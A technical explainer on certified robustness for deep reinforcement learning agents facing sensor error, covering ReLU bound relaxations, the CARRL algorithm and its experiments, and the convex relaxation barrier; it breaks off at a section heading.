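# Certified robustness to larger input uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning

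## Choosing an action when the state is known only to within a set

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to make a series of decisions by adjusting its behaviour to earn more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions based on sensor readings, which may be wrong. Research on certified robustness typically proves that, as long as the sensor error stays within a given limit, the network's estimate of an action's value cannot fall below a given number. These proofs work well for small errors, but they guarantee less as the permitted error grows, and an agent that relies on them can become so cautious that it never reaches its goal. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) presented CARRL, an algorithm that picks actions by their guaranteed values, and left to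 future research the problem of handling larger uncertainty without excessive caution and with a manageable amount of computation.

### States, rewards and Q-values

At each step the agent receives an observation of its environment, picks an action using a rule called its policy, and collects a numerical reward. The environment then moves to a new state, which includes everything about the situation that affects what happens next. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the agent's aim as the sum of its future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 at the end of a 15-step route and 0.84 at the end of a 17-step route, so the agent has a slight incentive to take the shorter one.

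Everett and colleagues tested their method on a collision-avoidance task, which is a good running example. A simulated vehicle travels towards a goal at a constant 1 metre per second while a second agent moves through the same space. The vehicle's 11 actions are heading changes, spaced evenly from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Its observation includes the goal, the size of both agents, and the other agent's position and velocity.

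To choose a heading, the vehicle needs to know what each one is worth from where it is now. That is the Q-value:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, starting in state s with action a

Here r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps, and the expectation averages over the environment's randomness. In a deep Q-network, a neural network takes the state as its input and has one output per action, and the ordinary rule picks the action with the highest output. These outputs are estimates learned from experience and may be wrong, so a proof that the network's Q-value stays above 0.2 does not prove that the vehicle will collect 0.2. Everett and colleagues assume for their analysis that training has reached the optimal values, but acknowledge that in reality it will not do so exactly.

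Suppose the sensor misplaces the second agent by half a metre. Given the wrong position, the network rates "straight on" highly, and the vehicle drives into the second agent. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models this kind of error formally, with an adversary that alters what the agent observes while the environment continues from the true state. Its example is a car that plans its route from a faulty GPS reading and hits a wall.

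### The perturbation set

The agent cannot undo the error in its observation, but it often knows how large the error can be. If a position sensor is accurate to 0.1 metres along each axis, the other agent must be in a 0.2-metre-wide square centred on the reading. The perturbation set contains every true state the agent considers possible given its observation, and the radius ε measures the set's size.

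What shape the set has depends on how one measures an error. The ℓ∞ norm of an error is its largest coordinate, ignoring signs. The ℓ2 norm is its ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. Writing ŝ for the observation, the two sets are:

- ℓ∞ ball: all states s with |sᵢ − ŝᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i
- ℓ2 ball: all states s with √(Σ(sᵢ − ŝᵢ)²) ≤ ε

With two uncertain coordinates, the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε is a square and the ℓ2 ball of the same radius is the disc that fits inside it. The corners of the square are only √2·ε from the centre, but with n coordinates the corners are √n·ε away. An agent that plays the Atari game Pong from four frames of 84 by 84 pixels has 28,224 inputs, so an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around its observation extends to a Euclidean distance of 168ε. A meaningful comparison between a radius in one norm and a radius in the other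 therefore depends on how many inputs are uncertain.

A single ε is also appropriate only when all inputs share a scale, as pixels do. A robot's inputs may mix metres, angles and joint torques, and some may be exact. Everett and colleagues therefore allow a separate εᵢ for each coordinate. In the collision task, they set it to zero for everything except the other agent's two position coordinates.

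Sensor noise often has no hard limit. For Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε to two standard deviations, which can usually be worked out from the sensor's datasheet. The set then covers about 95 percent of readings, so the guarantee holds with only that confidence. Zhang and colleagues let the set be any collection of neighbouring states suited to the task. They define it around the true state, as the observations an adversary may present, whereas Everett and colleagues define it around the observation. The two descriptions are equivalent for a ball of fixed radius, because the distance between the true state and the observation is the same measured from either one.

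The standard model of imperfect observation, the partially observable Markov decision process, assigns a probability to each observation in each state. Zhang and colleagues object that such probabilities cannot represent the worst case, an error that an opponent picks to do the most harm. Murphy notes that computing the best policy under partial observation is also intractable in general, even with a complete model of the environment. A set of possible states requires less information than a probability distribution over them, but it gives a state in its far corner as much weight in the decision as the state actually observed.

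### The robust choice

Given a perturbation set B, the robust choice is the action whose worst case is best:

a* = the action a that maximises min Q(s, a), the minimum running over all s in B

In an invented example, going straight on is worth 0.9 if the second agent is where the sensor puts it, but −0.2 if it is at the near edge of the set. Turning 18 degrees is worth 0.7 wherever in the set the second agent is. The ordinary rule uses the sensor's position and goes straight on, while the robust rule compares the worst-case values, −0.2 and 0.7, and turns. If the sensor was right, the vehicle has given up 0.2 by turning. This loss comes from the worst-case rule itself, so removing it requires a smaller set or a different rule rather than better mathematics.

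If action A is worth more than action B in every state of the set, then A's worst case is also better than B's, because B is worth even less in the state where A does worst. So the exact rule never picks an action when another is better in every state, but approximations to it can, as the example below will show.

Most of the mathematical tools for this problem come from image classification, where they are used to check whether a label can change rather than to choose an action. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, look for the largest ball around an image within which the classifier's label cannot change. For a given ball, the answer can be yes, no or unsure (Everett, 2021, *Neural Network Verification in Control*). Much work on reinforcement learning still does a similar check, testing whether an agent's preferred action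 can change anywhere in the set. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead, where the verifier checks whether "forward" ranks highest for any sensor reading in an ℓ∞ ball.

Checking whether the preferred action can change within the set helps an engineer decide whether to release a finished network, but it is much less useful to a vehicle already on the move. If the preferred heading can change, the vehicle must still take some heading, and the check does not identify which one. The change may even be harmless, since two neighbouring headings, 6 degrees apart, can swap ranks while both remain safe. Everett and colleagues add that classification usually treats all wrong labels as equally wrong, whereas some wrong actions are far worse than others, and that an action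 affects the situations the agent will face next. Q-values reflect both the severity of a wrong action and its later effects, so the robust method chooses an action by comparing Q-values rather than only checking whether their order is stable.

The set contains infinitely many states, and computing the exact minimum of the network's output over it takes too long for networks of realistic size (the problem is NP-complete). Practical methods therefore compute a certified lower bound for each action, a number provably no higher than the network's output anywhere in the set, and the agent takes the action with the highest bound. The difference between the bound and the true minimum is called the bound gap.

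### Passing a set through a ReLU network

A plain feed-forward network alternates two operations. An affine layer turns the numbers x from the previous layer into weighted sums, z = Wx + b, where training has settled the weights W and the offsets b. Each sum then goes through a nonlinear unit, most often a rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Positive inputs pass unchanged and negative ones become zero. Affine layers are easy to bound, so the kink at zero causes all the trouble.

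Suppose the input z of some unit stays between l and u as the state ranges over the perturbation set. If l is at least 0, the unit is active and passes its input on. If u is at most 0, it is inactive and outputs zero. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is undecided (also called "unstable" or "ambiguous" in papers on verification), because some states in the set switch it on and others switch it off. Active and inactive units cause no loss of precision, because a single straight line describes each of them exactly; *TorchLean* (2026), a treatment of neural networks in the proof-checking language Lean, sets this out case by case. A network without undecided units is one linear function over the whole set, and its minimum is easy to find exactly.

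Each undecided unit, meaning one whose input range straddles zero, can be on or off, so k of them give up to 2ᵏ combinations. A larger ε widens the range at each unit and leaves more of them undecided. Exact solvers have to search among these combinations. *Reluplex* (2017) did so for the prototype network of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, but according to Weng and colleagues, that kind of analysis can take a few hours for a single input to a network with 300 hidden units.

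Interval bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe it as follows. Enclose the possible values at each layer in a box, with centre μ and half-widths r. An affine layer turns this into a new box:

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The centre moves as any point would, and each new half-width adds up the largest deviations that the incoming values could contribute. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so one need only apply it to the two ends: the range from l to u becomes the range from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u). Repeating this through the network yields a lower bound for every Q-value, at about the cost of two ordinary passes.

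The boxes discard the relationships between values. Two units may depend on the same input and rise and fall together, yet the box allows one to be at its maximum while the other is at its minimum. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes the same loss at a single undecided unit, where the interval keeps the end values but discards the relation between input and output; in deep networks, the resulting bounds often become too wide to be useful. The method is still used in training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as central to all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods, and Gowal and colleagues had already found that networks can adapt during training until the crude boxes fit them closely.

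Weng and colleagues keep the connection by enclosing an undecided ReLU between two parallel lines:

u·z/(u − l) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), for z between l and u

The upper line is the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u), with slope u/(u − l). Since the ReLU is convex, its graph never rises above this chord. The lower line has the same slope but passes through the origin. Because the slope is between 0 and 1, this line stays below z when z is positive and below 0 when z is negative. The vertical distance between the two lines is −u·l/(u − l) everywhere. For a range from −ε to ε, this distance is ε/2, so the slack at the unit doubles when the radius doubles.

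To bound a Q-value from below, the method uses the lower line for each undecided unit with a positive weight and the upper line for each one with a negative weight. Applying this rule from the output back to the input gives a linear function of the state that lies below the Q-value throughout the set, and the minimum of a linear function over a ball has a simple formula. Using the same slope for both lines saves computation but, as Everett and colleagues point out, makes the bound less precise. Tighter relaxations let the lower slope vary.

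### One ReLU and two actions

The smallest possible network already shows how a correct bound can lead to a poor choice. Let the state s be a single number, and let

Q(A) = ReLU(s) and Q(B) = −0.3

so that B is worth −0.3 in every state. The agent observes 0, and the radius is ε, so s may be anything from −ε to ε. A ReLU cannot output a negative number, so the true worst case of A is 0 for every ε. A is better than B everywhere, and the exact rule always picks it.

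With the parallel bounds, by contrast, the unit is undecided with l = −ε and u = ε, so the slope is ε/(2ε) = 1/2 and the lower line is s/2. That line is lowest at s = −ε, where it equals −ε/2. The agent compares this value with −0.3 and switches to B when ε exceeds 0.6.

| Radius ε | True worst case of A | Parallel lower bound of A | Value of B | Action on the parallel bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
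| 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.3 | A |
| 0.6 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | tie |
| 1.0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.3 | B |
| 2.0 | 0 | −1.0 | −0.3 | B |

The table's bounds are correct at ε = 1, where A is never worth less than −0.5 and B is guaranteed −0.3. But the agent chooses B, which is worse than A in every state it considers possible. It gives up at least 0.3, and 1.3 if s is really 1. The whole loss comes from the bound gap, which is uneven across the two actions. B's value is constant, so its bound is exact, while A's bound falls as ε grows. If both bounds had fallen by the same amount, the agent would still have chosen A.

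Plain intervals happen to be exact here. Passing the range from −ε to ε through the ReLU gives the range from 0 to ε, whose lower end is the true worst case. The parallel lower line is tighter if the first action's value is instead Q(A) = ReLU(s) − s/2, which a network can represent by carrying s forward through a unit that is always active. This function equals |s|/2, so its true worst case is again 0. Intervals combine the lowest value of ReLU(s), which is 0, with the highest value of s/2, which is ε/2, and return −ε/2, although no single state produces both. The parallel lower line gives s/2 − s/2 = 0, which is exact. An agent using intervals would therefore abandon A beyond ε = 0.6, while one using the parallel line would keep it. Both bounds are sound, so an agent with time to compute both can use the higher of the two.

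### Size, gap and time

Comparing methods for larger uncertainty requires the size of the perturbation set, the bound gap and the computing time, because a result on any one of these means little without the other two. Everett describes the trade-off between computing time and conservatism as inherent in this kind of analysis, and notes that convex relaxations, which include the parallel lines, become looser as the input set grows.

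The radius ε gives the size of the uncertainty set only together with the norm, the units and the number of uncertain inputs. For example, a radius of 0.1 metres on two position coordinates describes a very different amount of uncertainty from a radius of 0.1 on every pixel of an image.

The bound gap is harder to measure because the true worst case is usually unknown. When only a couple of inputs are uncertain, one can sample the set densely and compare the lowest sampled Q-value with the certified bound. The sample may miss a lower value, so this difference is at least as large as the true gap. Many experiments report only the agent's reward, which depends on both the gap and how conservative the worst-case rule itself is.

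An agent that chooses actions by certified bounds must compute a new bound for every action at every step, so the bounds must be fast to compute. An analysis that takes an hour may be acceptable for checking a network before release, but it is too slow for choosing actions in the collision task, where the vehicle would travel 3.6 kilometres in that time.

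## CARRL: acting on certified lower bounds

CARRL changes only how a deep Q-network agent picks its actions after training, when its sensor may be wrong. The network itself is trained as usual, on exact observations. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019) introduced the method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* and tested it on collision avoidance and pole balancing. The journal version by Everett and colleagues, which passed review in January 2021, added a certificate for every decision, a test on the Atari game Pong and a comparison with bounds that require more computation.

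CARRL computes its certified lower bounds for an assumed radius ε and takes the action with the highest bound. If ε is zero, the bounds equal the network's outputs and the agent acts as it would without CARRL. The real error may differ from ε, and the agent may not know its size. Everett and colleagues prove their guarantees assuming that ε matches the size of the attack, but in the experiments they vary ε to find which value gives the most reward. If ε is smaller than the real error, the true state can lie outside the perturbation set, and then no guarantee holds.

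The same calculation works for agents whose network scores the actions directly instead of estimating their Q-values. CARRL computes a lower bound on each score and picks the action with the highest bound. Everett and colleagues describe this variant but ran their experiments with Q-networks.

### One linear bound for each action

The bounds come from Fast-Lin, an algorithm by Weng and colleagues that uses two parallel lines to bound each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative. On small image classifiers, their methods certified radii two to three times smaller than the exact ones, but took less than a ten-thousandth of the time of the exact solver Reluplex.

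The calculation goes through the network twice. The forward pass finds a lower limit l and an upper limit u for the input of every ReLU. These limits fix a slope for each unit: 1 if it is active, 0 if it is inactive and u/(u − l) if it is undecided. The backward pass starts at the output for one action. It multiplies the weight of each unit in the last hidden layer by that unit's slope, carries the products back through the weights of the layer before, and repeats this until it reaches the inputs:

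A⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ = A⁽ᵏ⁾ W⁽ᵏ⁾ D⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾

Here W⁽ᵏ⁾ contains the weights of layer k, and D⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ the slopes of the ReLUs that feed it. An undecided unit with a negative coefficient needs the upper of its two lines, which adds a constant. All such constants, together with the network's own offsets, go into a single number Γ. Writing A for the coefficients that remain at the inputs, the result is

Q(s, a) ≥ A·s + Γ for every state s in the set

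Each action has its own A and Γ. Minimising a linear function over a ball takes one more line of algebra. With s_adv as the observation at the centre of the set,

certified lower bound = −‖ε ⊙ A‖_q + A·s_adv + Γ

The last two terms give the linear function's value at the observation, and the first is the most that the error can lower it. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each coefficient by the radius of its own input. For a set defined by the ℓp norm, q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1, so q is 1 for an ℓ∞ set and 2 for an ℓ2 set. In the ℓ∞ case, the norm adds up the terms εᵢ|Aᵢ| because every input can move in its most harmful direction at once. The forward pass uses the enclosing box for every norm, so for an ℓ2 set it may count a unit as undecided even though no state in the ball would switch it.

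A made-up network with two inputs illustrates the arithmetic. Let

Q = ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(y − x + 1)

and suppose the agent observes x = 1 and y = 0, where Q is 1. The sensor may be off by 0.5 in x and by 0.25 in y. The input of the first ReLU then lies between 0.25 and 1.75, so that unit is active. The input of the second lies between −0.75 and 0.75, so that unit is undecided, with slope 1/2. Because the network subtracts it, the method replaces it by its upper line, (y − x + 1 + 0.75)/2, and obtains

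Q ≥ 1.5x + 0.5y − 0.875

At the observation this equals 0.625. The error in x can lower it by 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and the error in y by 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, which leaves a certified bound of −0.25. The true worst case is 0, at x = 0.5, so the bound gap is 0.25.

The example also shows why CARRL allows a separate radius for each input. A method with a single radius would have to use 0.5 for both inputs, and its bound would drop to −0.5. If y were known exactly, the bound would be 0. The true worst case is 0 each time, so assuming too much uncertainty about y loosens the bound unnecessarily.

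### What the certificate guarantees

If action A is worth 0.1 or less in some possible state, while action B is worth more than 0.1 in all of them, the exact worst-case rule does not choose A. CARRL also rejects A if B's certified lower bound exceeds 0.1, because A's bound cannot be higher than its true worst case. But if B's bound is far enough below its true worst case to fall under 0.1, CARRL may choose A.

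CARRL always chooses the same action as the exact rule when its lower bounds rank the actions in the same order as their true worst cases. This is usually impossible to check, except when the input set leaves no ReLU undecided.

Everett and colleagues call CARRL certifiably robust because it attaches a number, the certificate, to each decision. The certificate limits how much worse the chosen action can be than the best one:

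loss ≤ (largest upper bound of any action) − (lower bound of the chosen action)

The loss is the best action's Q-value in the true state minus the chosen action's. Because the true state lies in the set, the best action's Q-value is at most the largest upper bound, and the chosen action's is at least its lower bound. The loss is therefore at most the difference between these bounds. The agent can compute this certificate without knowing the true state or which action is best in it.

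The weakness is that the two bounds may come from different states. Let a single number s lie anywhere from −1 to 1, and let

Q(A) = s and Q(B) = s − 0.1

A is better than B by 0.1 in every state. The functions are linear, so all the bounds are exact. A lies between −1 and 1, and B between −1.1 and 0.9. CARRL compares the lower bounds, −1 and −1.1, and correctly chooses A, so it loses nothing. However, the certificate only guarantees a loss of at most 1 − (−1) = 2. This guarantee is loose because A reaches its upper bound at s = 1 and its lower bound at s = −1, and the true state cannot be both. With a radius of r instead of 1, the certified loss would be 2r, so it grows with the set even when one action is better in every state.

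Comparing the actions within the same state removes the problem. Everett describes how verifiers for image classifiers do this by bounding the difference between two outputs rather than each output separately. In the example, Q(B) − Q(A) is −0.1 for every s, which proves that A is always the better action. The backward pass could produce such bounds for CARRL if it started from the difference between two actions' output weights. For the collision-avoidance agent, which has 11 actions, the chosen action would have to be compared with each of the other ten.

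Even a tighter certificate would apply only to the network's estimates. If those estimates are within α of the true values, the permitted loss grows by 2α. Everett and colleagues point out that this allowance does not change which action CARRL picks, since it lowers every bound equally. The certificate also covers only a single decision. An optimal Q-value assumes optimal choices from the next step on, but the agent will face another uncertain observation at each of those steps. Adding up the certificates along a trajectory does not, in general, bound the total reward lost.

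### Cartpole and collision avoidance

To attack an agent, Everett and colleagues first find the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state. They then shift each uncertain input by the full permitted amount, using a single gradient calculation to find the direction that pushes the network towards that action. The attack is designed for agents that take the action with the highest Q-value, so the results don't show how CARRL would perform against an attacker who knows about it. A second set of tests uses uniform random noise.

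In cartpole, a standard control task, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. It earns a reward of 1 for every step, up to 200, until the pole leans more than 12 degrees. The agent's network is tiny, with two hidden layers of four units each. Everett and colleagues applied the same radius to all four inputs: the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and angular speed of the pole. An attack of size 0.075 cut the undefended agent's average reward from 200 to 105, and CARRL with ε = 0.1 brought it back to 200. For the pole's angle, which the task measures in radians, an ε of 0.1 is 5.7 degrees, almost half of the permitted lean. At larger values of ε, however, the reward declined steeply at every attack size.

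The best ε was close to the size of the attack when the agent was under attack, but smaller than the noise when the noise was random. Lütjens and colleagues had found the same with random noise of size 0.25, which cut the undefended agent's reward from 199 to 141. CARRL with an ε of 0.05 brought it back up to 180. Their likely explanation is that an attacker always goes to the edge of the permitted range, while most random errors fall well inside it.

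The collision-avoidance agent had a larger network, with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the other agent drove straight to its goal without giving way. As ε increased, the number of collisions fell. The reward also rose until ε reached about 0.1 metres, with the largest gains under the strongest disturbances (an attack of 0.23 metres and noise of 0.5 metres). When ε exceeded about 0.2 metres, the reward dropped sharply.

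An agent can collide less often and still earn less reward, because one that never reaches the goal avoids the collision penalty but misses the much larger reward for arriving. Everett and colleagues show an extreme case at ε = 2.0 with perfectly accurate observations, where the agent runs away from the other agent and does not reach its goal.

Some of CARRL's successes fall outside its guarantee. Lütjens and colleagues show a run in which both agents have a radius of 0.5 metres and noise shifts the observed position by up to 0.4 metres along each axis. The undefended agent collides, while CARRL with ε = 0.1 passes safely. The guarantee applies only when the true position is within 0.1 metres of the reading on both axes, which happens about one time in sixteen with noise of that size. It therefore did not cover most of the agent's decisions, but the agent still benefited from keeping a greater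 distance.

Everett and colleagues also tested CARRL with exact observations but a hostile second agent, which steered, with a set probability each second, towards where the CARRL agent was about to be. A positive ε again earned more reward than ε = 0 at every probability tested, though the improvement was smaller than under false observations. CARRL has no model of hostile behaviour, but it helped because an agent that allows for error in its neighbour's position gives that neighbour more room.

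Computing the bounds added little time. On one desktop processor, a pass through the collision-avoidance network took 0.30 milliseconds on average, and a pass that also computed bounds for all 11 actions took 1.85 milliseconds. The figures for cartpole were 0.24 and 0.68 milliseconds. The 2019 version examined the actions one after another and needed about 20 milliseconds per decision, during which the vehicle moves only 2 centimetres.

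### Would tighter bounds have changed the decisions?

Fast-Lin uses one upper and one lower line for each undecided ReLU. A linear program can use several lines below the ReLU at once and find the lowest Q-value consistent with all of them. Its bound is at least as high as Fast-Lin's and never higher than the true worst case, but it takes far longer to compute. Everett and colleagues ran the collision-avoidance agent with both kinds of bound to see how much the extra computation would help.

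Tighter bounds made very little difference where CARRL worked well. For ε below 0.1, the two versions chose the same action on more than 99 percent of the time steps over 60 episodes. Above 0.1, their choices diverged as Fast-Lin's bounds became overly conservative, but the rewards still differed only slightly. Fast-Lin did a little better when ε was too small for the attack and a little worse when ε was too large, because its looser bounds act much like a somewhat larger ε.

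However, the linear program also has a bound gap, so the comparison cannot show how often either version would agree with the exact rule. The 99 percent figure applies to a range of ε in which the agent was not yet overcautious.

Everett and colleagues also measured the gap more directly by dense sampling. For a small set, the certified bounds were close to the lowest sampled values. For the largest of the three sets they plotted, the rightmost heading had a lowest sampled value of 0.3 and a certified bound of 0.16, so the gap was at most 0.14 on a scale where reaching the goal is worth 1.

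The slanted lower line causes this. At the left end of an undecided unit's range, the line falls to u·l/(u − l), while the ReLU outputs 0. (The journal article prints the denominator as u + l, which would be zero for any range centred on zero.) The gap between the line and the ReLU grows with ε and spreads through later layers. Everett and colleagues considered a lower line with an adjustable slope a minor change and left it for future work. They later tightened the bounds by splitting the input set.

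A simpler precaution would be to treat the other agent as large enough to cover every position it might occupy. Everett and colleagues tried this for two observed positions and compared the Q-values of two headings. In both cases, enlarging the agent gave lower values than the certified bounds did, so the certified bounds were less pessimistic, though not exact.

### Pong, where the worst case was exact

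In Pong, the agent moves a paddle to return a ball, and its final reward is its points minus its opponent's, from −21 to 21. Everett and colleagues used a much larger network than before, with three convolutional layers, which are commonly used for images, and two fully connected layers. The attacker finds the ball and redraws it up to 7 pixels lower. An undefended agent then places its paddle too low and misses.

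CARRL did not need certified bounds for this task. If the attacker can lower the ball by at most ε pixels, the real ball is 0 to ε whole pixels higher than it appears, which gives ε + 1 possible states. The network evaluates all of them in parallel, and each action's lowest Q-value across these states is its exact worst case.

Over 50 games for each combination of ε and attack, the reward rose with ε, peaked when ε roughly equalled the size of the attack, and then fell. The bound gap was zero throughout, so it did not cause the fall. The agent lost points by guarding against balls higher than any the attacker could have disguised. Errors in the network might have contributed, but they seem a less likely cause here than in collision avoidance, because balls a few pixels higher up are common in Pong.

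With ε = 7, the perturbation set in this test had just eight members, which differed only in the height of the Pong ball. Computing bounds is far harder over an ℓ∞ ball that lets each of the 28,224 inputs vary independently, and the Pong result is not evidence that CARRL would work there.

### How CARRL fared in other hands

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, compared CARRL with newer defences on four Atari games and four driving tasks. They averaged the scores of five trained agents over 50 episodes each. The table shows the scores of CARRL and their undefended agent with accurate observations and under a ten-step gradient attack of size 0.1.

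| Task | Undefended, accurate | Undefended, attacked | CARRL, accurate | CARRL, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −19 | 13 | 6 |
| Freeway | 29 | 2 | 18.5 | 15.4 |
| BankHeist | 1,350 | 0 | 849 | 790 |
| RoadRunner | 42,970 | 10,003 | 26,510 | 22,100 |
| Highway driving | 24.8 | 15.2 | 24.4 | 12.4 |
| Merging | 14.9 | 10.4 | 12.6 | 12.0 |
| Roundabout | 10.3 | 3.9 | 9.8 | 5.9 |
| Intersection | 9.3 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 9.0 |

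On Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner, CARRL gives up 36 to 38 percent of the undefended agent's score when observations are unperturbed, but the attack then lowers its score by only 7 to 17 percent. CARRL gives up less on the driving tasks, and on three of them it outscores the undefended agent under attack. The exception is highway driving, where CARRL scored lower than the undefended agent. A different attack of size 0.15 widened that gap to 4.9 against 13.6, although scores on this task varied widely.

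Belaire and colleagues attribute the poor scores when observations are accurate to the worst-case objective, which they consider overly conservative. A loose bound would also lower the scores, so their results do not establish that the objective is the cause.

### Three sources of conservatism

CARRL can lose reward at a large ε because of the bound gap, the worst-case rule or errors in the Q-network, and a remedy for one of these may not fix the others.

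Loose bounds are the problem that better mathematics can address most directly. They account for the gap between 0.3 and 0.16 in the sampled example, and for at least some of the decisions where Fast-Lin and the linear program disagreed. A tighter relaxation or more computing time reduces the looseness, and an exact solver would remove it.

The worst-case rule still reduces reward when every bound is exact, as Pong shows. Lütjens and colleagues make the same argument for collision avoidance, where an agent with a perfect Q-function could still run away or stop if the set is so large that any heading might lead to a collision. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, after robots that stand still in a crowd because no path is certain to be free.

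Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2023), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, propose a different rule. At each step, they subtract the lowest reward an action would earn in any nearby state from the reward it would earn in the observed state. Their agent learns to keep the sum of these differences small, so it avoids situations where a false observation would greatly reduce its reward. They concede that this can make an agent too cautious in tasks where few states are risky, so they use another network to switch between following the cautious policy and pursuing reward.

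Too much caution during training can also weaken an agent's guarantee. In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) trained agents with increasing degrees of risk aversion and certified a lower bound on each agent's performance under attack, using a different kind of certificate from CARRL's. The bound rose at first and then declined, because the most risk-averse policies had become too conservative.

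A large uncertainty set contains states that the agent rarely met in training, where the Q-network's estimates are prone to error. One badly underestimated state is enough to lower an action's worst-case value. Lütjens and colleagues thought this was the likely reason their agent ran away from the obstacle, since it had explored relatively little of the state space. Everett and colleagues add that the problem can reinforce itself, because a very cautious action may take the vehicle into unfamiliar states where the estimates are even worse. Exact bounds would reproduce these errors, and the allowance α does not help because it is the same for familiar and unfamiliar states. In his 2021 tutorial, Everett still listed accounting for poorly explored states with a guarantee as an open problem.

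No experiment measures how much each of the three contributes to the loss in collision avoidance. The small difference in reward between Fast-Lin and the linear program suggests that moderately tighter bounds would not have restored the agent's performance at a large ε, though exact bounds might have.

Right after explaining why the ReLU bounds loosen, Everett and colleagues suggested "expanding the possible uncertainty magnitudes without excessive conservatism and while maintaining computational efficiency" as a possible "area of future research". From the context, by "conservatism" they mainly meant the bound gap, but their Pong result implies that an agent with no bound gap can still be too cautious.

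## The 22-CPU-year test of convex relaxations

CARRL loses some reward because Fast-Lin's parallel lines leave slack around each undecided ReLU. Enclosing the ReLUs more tightly would reduce that slack. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured how much this can improve the bounds. They used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the tightest bounds that a large family of methods allows for a range of image classifiers, and found them only slightly better than bounds that take far less computation.

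### From intervals to the triangle

Four common relaxations differ in the lines they use to bound an undecided ReLU, whose input z ranges from a negative l to a positive u.

- Intervals use two horizontal lines, at 0 and at u.
- Fast-Lin uses the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u) and a parallel line through the origin.
- CROWN, an algorithm from 2018, keeps the chord but lets the lower line αz take any slope α from 0 to 1.
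- The triangle relaxation keeps the chord and requires the output to be at least 0 and at least z. No smaller convex region contains the ReLU's graph.

CROWN usually adapts the slope to each unit. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes the rule as choosing whichever slope, 0 or 1, leaves the smaller area between the lines. The slope is 0 if |l| is at least u and 1 otherwise. For l = −3 and u = 1, the area is 4 with intervals, 3 with Fast-Lin, 2 with CROWN and 1.5 with the triangle.

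A smaller area usually gives a better bound on the Q-value, but not always. Suppose an action is worth

Q = 1 − ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s)

and s lies between −ε and ε. This function equals 1 − |s|, so its true worst case is 1 − ε. Intervals allow both ReLUs to output ε at once, although one of them is always zero, and return 1 − 2ε. The chords are (s + ε)/2 for the first ReLU and (−s + ε)/2 for the second. Their sum is ε, because s cancels, so every method that uses the chord returns the exact 1 − ε. If another action is worth 0.2 in every state, an agent using intervals abandons this one when ε passes 0.4, while an agent using chords correctly keeps it up to 0.8.

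The table adds the two functions from the earlier ReLU example, on which the parallel lines and the intervals each failed once.

| Q-value, for s from −ε to ε | True worst case | Intervals | Fast-Lin | CROWN's usual rule | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(s) | 0 | 0 | −ε/2 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(s) − s/2 | 0 | −ε/2 | 0 | −ε/2 | 0 |
| 1 − ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) | 1 − ε | 1 − 2ε | 1 − ε | 1 − ε | 1 − ε |

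CROWN fixes Fast-Lin's error in the first row but introduces one in the second, where a slope of 1/2 would have been exact. It chooses the slope from the unit alone, although the best slope depends on how the rest of the network uses the unit's output. The triangle is exact in all three rows because it keeps both lower lines, but it requires solving a linear program with three constraints per undecided unit instead of a single backward pass.

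### One limit for many methods

By 2019 researchers had published many such methods, which looked quite different from one another. Some started from the constraints above, known as the primal view in optimisation theory. Others took the dual view, which allows the layers' equations to be violated but adds a penalty for each violation. For any choice of penalty coefficients, the minimum of the penalised problem is a valid lower bound on the network's output, so a dual method looks for the coefficients that give the highest bound.

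Salman and colleagues put both groups into one framework, which covers every method that encloses each nonlinear layer separately, given lower and upper limits on each of that layer's inputs. Fast-Lin and CROWN are quick, greedy ways of solving the primal problem, since the line for each unit is chosen independently of the others. A dual algorithm by Wong and Kolter gives the same bounds as Fast-Lin when its lower slopes are u/(u − l), and the same as CROWN when it uses CROWN's slopes.

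Some dual methods penalize violations of the original ReLU equations rather than of relaxed ones. Salman and colleagues proved that this apparent advantage does not tighten the best achievable bound. With the best possible Lagrange multipliers, the bound equals that of the best layer-by-layer convex relaxation, which for ReLU networks is the triangle linear program. They call this common limit the convex relaxation barrier.

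### What the experiment found

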